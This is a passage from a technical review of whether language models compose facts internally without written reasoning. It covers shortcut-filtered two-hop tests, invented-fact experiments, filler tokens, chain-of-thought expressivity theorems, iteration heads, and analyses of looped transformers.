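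### How a shortcut inflates the score

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 two-hop questions correctly. For 40 of those 50, it has memorised a direct link from the first entity to the answer because its training text mentioned the two together. The other 10 correct answers are among the 60 questions without such a link, so the test gives evidence of composition on 17% of those questions, although the overall score is 50%.

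*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth. A model can answer "United States" without working out that the year was 1984. Many pages about Johansson mention the United States, which is also a good guess whenever a question asks for a country.

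The researchers excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, as well as those a model could guess or answer from part of the question. They then counted how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out any reasoning. The best models did so 80% of the time when the bridge entity linking the two facts was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

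A gap this wide suggests that models don't have one general way of joining any two facts they know. The gap also fits the concept swaps in Claude, which worked much better for countries than for the other categories. One possible reason is that ordinary text often links a place to its country and then to that country's capital or currency, which trains the model to use countries in the second hop. Text probably links a person's birth year to an unrelated event much less often. But countries are also so closely tied to their cities and famous people that parallel recall could account for part of the 80%.

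This kind of filtering can't be perfect either, since nobody outside the laboratories can search all of a commercial model's training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) avoided the problem by using invented facts.

### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains that each link a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned models on questions and answers about each fact separately, in 30 wordings, and then asked two-hop questions, such as where Russ's spouse was born. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, both with and without written reasoning, so the models could learn the skill. The other 243 chains were for testing.

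Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts. They could usually combine them if they first wrote down the spouse's name, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Even a slight preference for the right city would have lowered the two open models' loss, but throughout training their loss was about the same as on answers shuffled at random.

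Storing facts in the wrong layers doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, it finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts ended up in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy remained poor, and the loss stayed close to chance. Rewarding the model for representing the spouse at layer 10 didn't help either.

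Zhang and colleagues' small transformers had a similar problem because their upper layers, even with their own copy of the facts, couldn't look one up from the hidden state that the first hop produced. This might also explain the failure in Llama, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test for it.

The models did much better when only one of the facts was invented. After training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often correctly answer the question "Who created Kevin's favourite programming language?" No training document connects this Kevin with Python's creator, so the model can't have memorised the answer. Balesni and colleagues regard this as definitive evidence that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning.

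Together, the two results suggest that composition is limited by how the model has stored the second fact. The model saw Python's creator in a huge variety of contexts during pretraining, but it learned Hay's birthplace during fine-tuning from a few dozen rewordings of one question. Similarly, the small transformers could use a new fact in the first hop as long as they had practised the second hop. A failure to combine two invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a model can't combine facts from pretraining.

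The Python result could also come from parallel recall. While learning about Kevin, the model might attach to his name everything it associates with Python, including who created it. "Kevin" and "created" would then be enough to produce the answer. The model would still be combining two separately learned facts, but it wouldn't need to identify Python first and then recall its creator.

Models also succeeded with two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is less convincing, because a model could beat chance by naming any city that the document mentions. One of the researchers agreed in a later online discussion that they should have compared the results with that kind of guessing.

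### A shortcut that works on new content

Invented content doesn't rule out every shortcut. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on arithmetic problems in which each line uses the result of another. When every training problem listed its lines in the order of the calculation, the models learned to work through them step by step and also did well on problems outside the training range. When the lines came in varied orders, the models learned a method that gives similar results on many problems but fails on others.

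Given "x = 4 + 3, y = x − 2, z = y + 5", a model can find z without working out x or y by adding the numbers with the signs in front of them, as 4 + 3 − 2 + 5 = 10. The order of the lines doesn't matter. This method fails if the second line is "y = 9 − x", because the minus sign applies to everything inside x. The correct sum is then 9 − 4 − 3 + 5 = 7, but adding the numbers as written gives 21. The models trained on varied orders failed on problems like this, where a line subtracts a variable.

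Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in large language models. A model could therefore score high on arithmetic without written steps mostly by solving problems that don't involve subtracting a variable.

### Two, three and four hops through known facts

In January 2026, a researcher published a test that uses only real facts and has questions of up to four hops. One two-hop question, for example, is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The first hop always gives a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's seats in the House of Representatives. That number identifies an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. Longer questions then ask for a further fact, such as the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

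This design makes shortcuts unlikely. Tesla and radon are unrelated, so text rarely mentions both. Each type of question has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. The researcher also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model can treat that phrase almost as another name for Andrew Johnson, and resolving it would hardly count as a hop.

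To check that the facts weren't too obscure, the researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 each hop as a separate question, and it got 99.7% of them right. It also got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. The table shows how accurately two other models answered when they had to respond immediately, with and without filler tokens (a count from 1 to 300 after the question).

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
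| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions. On three-hop questions it scored 3.9%, which is no better than guessing. Every model tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models generally did better, though Opus 4 beat the later Opus 4.5.

The filler contains no information about the question, but it nearly doubled Opus 4's score on two hops and Gemini's on three. The model writes nothing before its answer, so the researcher counts this as a single forward pass. The same researcher's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, reports a smaller gain for Opus 4.5 on competition maths, from 45% to 51%. Previous work had found no benefit in models released before 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that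 500 filler tokens added 12 percentage points to Astra's baseline of 77% on competition maths.

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so its scores may partly reflect written reasoning. The researcher wrote the beginning of each reply for the model and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. The service that relayed the responses could still have removed some reasoning before the researcher saw it. The researcher puts the chance that something like this greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. Gemini failed on four-hop questions, which is evidence against such inflation because written reasoning would make those questions easy. The limit of 20 output tokens also left little room for hidden reasoning, and raising it barely changed the scores.

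If Gemini, with filler, has a 60% chance of completing each hop after the first, it should get about 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the actual 34%, and about 22% of four-hop questions, well above chance. Its actual four-hop score is near chance, which suggests that the fourth hop is harder than the earlier ones. The model may be running out of layers, though the longer questions also use a different mix of facts.

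With filler, Opus 4 scored higher on a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts (52%, up from 31%), but Gemini scored slightly lower (53%, down from 60%). If Opus 4's result holds up, a model must be able not only to state a fact when asked but also to retrieve it easily in the middle of another computation.

### Parallel facts, dependent steps and links in the prompt

The same researcher also tested whether models have more difficulty retrieving several facts or using one result to find the next. In 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao had predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts without written reasoning by 2026. Gao gave the example of adding uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered this correctly in all 128 attempts.

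On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Gemini 89%. The researcher then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one very easy lookup at the end. Opus 4.5's score fell to 7% and Gemini's to 36%. The models can retrieve two facts in parallel and add them, but they often can't use the total to look something up. Biran and colleagues' account of late hops would predict this, because the total has to appear early enough for later layers to use it. Alternatively, the hidden state might contain the total in a form that doesn't work for looking up an element. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

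In another experiment, the researcher put a table for each hop in the prompt, such as a list of years and prizewinners, so that Opus 4.5 only had to match names and numbers. When the prompt repeated the tables and the question, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Its difficulty with longer questions therefore seems to come mainly from retrieving stored facts partway through a forward pass, and much less from following the chain. Pointer doubling can also help when the links are in the prompt, so even the four-hop result doesn't show that the model used a separate group of layers for each hop.

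## Extra computation: written steps, filler tokens and looped layers

When Claude Opus 4.5 can reason in writing, it easily answers the multi-hop questions that models get wrong when they must answer immediately. Gaps like this suggest a rival account, in which strong reasoning comes mainly from running the model many times and each forward pass contributes little. How plausible this is depends on what a written step adds and how much composition still happens inside each pass.

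### How a written token gets around the fixed number of layers

Suppose a model must start with 3, add 4, double the result, subtract 5, triple it, add 8 and double it again. The running results are 7, 14, 9, 27, 35 and 70. If the model works through them in order in one forward pass, each result has to appear in a later layer than the previous result. If 27 first appears in layer 30 of a 32-layer model, only two layers remain for the last two steps.

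If the model instead writes "27", that number becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so even layer 1 can use it. All 32 layers are then available for the last two steps. A model that can do two dependent steps per pass could write just 14, 27 and 70, while a model that can do only one would have to write all six results.

A written token makes a result from a late layer available to the first layer, which attention to earlier positions can't do alone. A head in layer 5 reads what earlier positions held on entering layer 5, so only layer 31 and later layers can read a result that first appeared in layer 30. But the token carries little besides the result, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits.

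### The theorem on chain of thought

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much power written tokens add. They write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing $t(n)$ tokens before its answer, where $n$ is the length of the input. Their main result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

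The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side is the set it can solve with about $t(n) + \log n$ cells of memory. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The consequences depend on how fast the written reasoning grows with the length of the input.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
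| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | At most the problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Any finite automaton, such as the ball under three cups |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

A logarithmic number of tokens may add very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem where it would help.

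To prove the left side, they built a transformer that writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The token records what the machine wrote and how it moved. To take the next step, the transformer has to know what the current tape cell contains, so it adds up all the earlier moves to find the cell and then looks for the last time the machine wrote there. But attention computes averages, so at step $i$ it produces $x/i$ instead of the cell number $x$, and the same cell gets different values at different times. Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a fixed length, removes the $i$:

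$$\text{norm}\left(\tfrac{x}{i}, \tfrac{1}{i}, -\tfrac{x}{i}, -\tfrac{1}{i}\right) = \frac{(x, 1, -x, -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2 + 2}}$$

Two steps now match if and only if they concern the same cell. Each written token therefore depends on several operations in order, with later layers using what earlier ones computed. Even in the theorem that best supports the rival account, repeated passes work only because each pass combines computations across layers in this way.

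The construction uses idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. It doesn't show that training would produce these weights. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that $T$ written tokens are enough for any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve.

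These are worst-case results, and typical questions can be much easier. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) considers combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects. If the rearrangements are uniformly random, a shallow circuit can work out whether the result is odd or even, but under a standard type of conjecture it can do little better than guess among the 60 rearrangements of that parity. For a skewed distribution over the even rearrangements, a shallow circuit is right on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, though it still cannot solve the worst cases. A problem can therefore require written steps in theory while a single pass answers almost every question in a test.

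### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied how trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer produce each written step. In one task, the model reads up to 32 numbers and writes a running state for each one, using the rule $s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 11. To write $s_t$, it needs the previous state, which is the token it has just written, and the input $x_t$, which is further back.

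They worked out a circuit that could do this, and trained models developed it:

- The head in layer 1 attends to a marker at the end of the input. The MLP compares the marker's position with the current one to work out which step comes next.
- The head in layer 2 uses that step number to find $x_t$.
- The MLP in layer 2 combines $x_t$ with the previous state to produce the new one.

The researchers call this an iteration head. Accuracy stayed perfect when they forced the attention to follow the pattern exactly, and fell almost to chance when they blocked either head from attending to its main target.

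Fetching the inputs, a form of variable routing that uses the written text as memory, is largely separate from the calculation. After training a model only to copy its input, the researchers retrained just the second MLP to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data.

The second head can't find $x_t$ until the first layer has located the end of the input, so each written step relies on composition across layers. One-layer models did much worse on the modulo-11 task even with written steps. But a one-layer model learned to write correct steps for the odd-or-even task, so not every written chain needs this circuit.

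Larger models seem to have related mechanisms. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* cites Dutta and colleagues, who found attention heads that reuse earlier written results. However, models don't always depend on the content of the steps. Pan and colleagues describe studies in which worked examples with invalid reasoning still led models to correct answers, as long as the examples were coherently structured. They also cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which chain of thought helped mainly with maths and symbolic logic. The rival account is therefore most plausible for problems with many dependent steps, and much less plausible for questions that mostly require knowledge.

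### What reasoning training adds

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which typically rewards correct final answers. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the He group that studied grokking) compared two ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One version was trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and the other on sequences of operations, each acting on the previous result. Both were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and then tested on problems of length up to 30.

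Training on single operations often improved those operations but did little for sequences, while training on sequences improved both the sequences and, in most cases, preserved or improved the single operations. The difference was largest when the model had to build a tree by working out several branches and merging their results. Every version of the model was almost perfect at the single steps, but the version trained only on them soon fell to near zero on the whole task.

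Part of the explanation is that small errors accumulate over many steps. He et al. add that a long task produces intermediate states that did not appear in the model's training on single steps.

This suggests that reasoning training improves how models manage a long chain of steps, which is a different skill from doing each step well. This fits the finding that long-reasoning models have about the same effective depth as ordinary ones. But He and colleagues measured only the models' answers, so the training might also have changed the computation within each forward pass.

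### Decoding hidden computation across filler tokens

Written steps give a model extra positions to compute at and let it send results back to the first layer. Filler tokens, such as a fixed row of dots, provide only the extra positions because they can't carry results back. The number of layers therefore limits how long a chain of dependent operations can be, regardless of how many dots follow the question.

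Filler still improves accuracy. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) investigated why in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Without filler, up to 16% of the attention from DeepSeek's answer position went to the question. With filler, that share dropped to 3% or 4% at the same layer, and 13% to 18% went to the filler dots, which in turn attended to the question.

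The logit lens showed the first fact at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the lens still showed both facts but not the sum, so the model seems to have retrieved the facts but failed to combine them.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. They replaced the states that the answer position could read from the dots in one question with the corresponding states from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking, and became the model's answer in 13% of pairs. The dots therefore influence the answer, but the model usually doesn't depend on them alone.

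A finer test used pairs of two-fact questions that differed only in the first fact. Replacing the 12 positions where that fact was most readable had 93% of the effect of replacing the whole filler region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect. In this test, the positions where a fact could be decoded closely matched those where it was used.

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on systems of equations. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The comparison was visual and covered only one task, but the result fits what the architecture allows. Filler seems to give the model more positions in which to combine features across layers, while written steps let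 it start again from the first layer.

The researchers could also recover intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the dots and asked a second language model to infer what the first had been computing. Its top two guesses included the right values 82% to 94% of the time. Some of this success probably came from the second model's own knowledge. On DeepSeek's two-fact questions, it scored 82% with the full list and 39% when the researchers replaced both true values with random numbers. It could have worked out the missing values from element names elsewhere in the list.

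### Models that reason in hidden vectors

A model can also feed a whole vector, instead of a token, back into its first layer, which avoids the 17-bit limit. CODI learns to do this by imitating a version of itself that writes out its steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* tests whether such a model carries out every step, using three-layer transformers that produce six hidden vectors before answering. The task is like the one used to study iteration heads, but with arithmetic modulo 50.

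On two-hop problems, probes could read the intermediate result throughout, and the researchers tested which positions affected the answer. They changed an early input, which made the answer wrong, then restored the original state at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker before the first vector brought accuracy back to 100%. Restoring the first vector recovered about 80% and the second about 70%, but restoring later vectors had no effect, even though probes could still read the intermediate result there. Information from the last input went directly to the answer position by a separate route.

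On three-hop problems, the model formed both intermediate results. On problems with four or more hops, and as many as 31, usually only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Varying the number of hidden vectors from 1 to 20 didn't produce a longer chain.

The arithmetic helps explain how a model can do this. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of what came before no longer matters. With a modulus of 50, 59% of the possible multipliers lose some information. The answer to a 31-hop problem may therefore depend mostly on the last few inputs. When the researchers used a prime modulus such as 41, no step lost information, accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate result was no longer readable. They found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they directly controlled how much information each step lost.

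The model might also merge several operations without computing the left-to-right results, and these tests could miss that. But its failure with prime moduli suggests that it hadn't learned a general method, whether left-to-right or merged. Extra passes allow more steps, but a model may still learn only a partial shortcut.

### Looped layers

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared looped transformers, which reuse a block of layers, with ordinary transformers of the same total depth. A single layer looped 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for 12 separate layers and 0% for one layer used once.

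They also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. In the table, "4 × 6" means four layers looped six times. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other columns give average accuracy in percent.

| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
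| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Looping four layers six times nearly tripled the score on the simple reasoning tasks, which involve finding a variable's value after at most one extra assignment. The looped model beat the 24-layer model on these tasks, although the 24-layer model has more parameters and predicts text better. The looped model remained well behind on questions answered from memory. Extra depth therefore helps a model follow assignments even without adding weights, while recall depends more on the number of weights.

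The researchers also trained an ordinary 24-layer model, without a loop, to keep successive blocks of four layers similar. Its score on maths word problems rose from 29.3% to 36.4%, with almost no change in perplexity. This resembles how sharing weights repaired failures at the second hop, but these tests don't show that the cause is the same.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped model can simulate a chain of thought with one loop per written step. Their construction reproduces the result of $m$ written steps when the model always picks its most likely token (*Looped Transformers*, 2026). According to the same review, their one-layer model follows $p$ hops in $\lfloor \log_2 p \rfloor + 2$ loops, which equals the number of layers in Sanford and colleagues' doubling construction.

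Geiping and colleagues built Huginn, a larger looped model with two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and can run up to 50 loops, or 204 layers in total. Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops dramatically improved its performance on reasoning tasks, but this doesn't show what each loop computes.

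### Do the loops take steps?

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models on a task with known intermediate results. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model must say where a walk of up to 15 hops from a given node ends. With four layers looped eight times, all five training runs learned the task. With 32 separate layers and the same training settings, no run learned it, but four of five did at a lower learning rate. The loop made the solution easier to learn but was not necessary.

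On eight-hop questions, probes showed the looped model advancing by roughly one node per loop. A model with 16 loops mostly did the same and finished by the 12th loop, while a model with only four loops advanced several hops per loop. By contrast, when the 32-layer model answered four-hop questions, the probes found no node beyond the start in the first 25 layers, and then found all four between layers 26 and 30. Since the probes covered only the position just before the answer, earlier layers may have been joining links elsewhere in the prompt, as pointer doubling would.

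The researchers then replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one from a question about the same cycle but a different starting node. When they did this late enough in the loops, the model always gave the answer for the other starting node, which shows that it uses the state. A stricter test moved the state into a prompt with a different cycle. If the state held only the current node, the model should continue from that node along the new links. This happened in only one of five training runs. In the others, the state probably carried more than the current node, so the steps weren't fully independent of the cycle they came from.

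*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models had to combine a sequence of operations. The models solved about as many positions per loop as the training length divided by the number of training loops, so a model trained on 32 operations with eight loops would solve about four per loop. On the same kind of task, ordinary transformers learned to merge operations in parallel, while looped ones worked through them in order. Looking for sequential steps can therefore reveal composition in a looped model but miss it in an ordinary one.

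Looped models trained on ordinary text look much less like this. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) decoded Huginn's hidden states with the logit lens and with the model's own closing layers, and Sesodia and colleagues describe the paper's evidence for a step-by-step chain as limited. The decoding method may partly explain this. In Sesodia and colleagues' own small models, the logit lens followed every hop in only one training run for each number of loops, and probes usually did better.

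Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, examined Huginn and three other looped models, mostly on school maths problems. In every model except Ouro, the hidden states quickly approached a fixed cycle, in which each layer produced nearly the same state on every loop. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) points out that Ouro reads the prompt only once, while Huginn rereads it on every loop. Blayney and colleagues found that rereading the input usually makes the states more stable.

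Once a state stops changing, further loops can't add intermediate results, so any composition has to happen before then. In Huginn, a probe for the answers to science questions improved over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. Blayney and colleagues call this iterative refinement, although a rising score could also come from a few composed steps early on. Within each loop, most of the models repeated the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once. Later loops in Ouro moved the state away from a readable prediction and then back to one, so they did more than make a series of small corrections.

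More loops can also make a model's output worse. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that some looped models become less accurate when they run for more loops than they did in training. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in text by gradually removing noise, gives an example where extra loops replaced a correct token with a wrong one.

Tests on practical tasks don't establish what the loops do. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared a looped version of Llama 3.2 1B with the original after the same fine-tuning. Accuracy on requests that needed several calls to one tool rose from 14% to 31%. But those calls didn't depend on one another, and accuracy on single calls also rose, from 30% to 44%.

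*Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) tests the loops more directly by skipping most of them. A small added network predicts the state just before the last loop from the state after the first, so the model can run only those two loops. This works to some extent, which suggests that much of what the middle loops do is predictable from the first. In a model called Inkling, however, running the last loop from the predicted state improved accuracy on three-hop questions. At least that loop seems to do computation necessary for multi-hop answers, though the gain could come from either a further hop or a better estimate of an answer already present.
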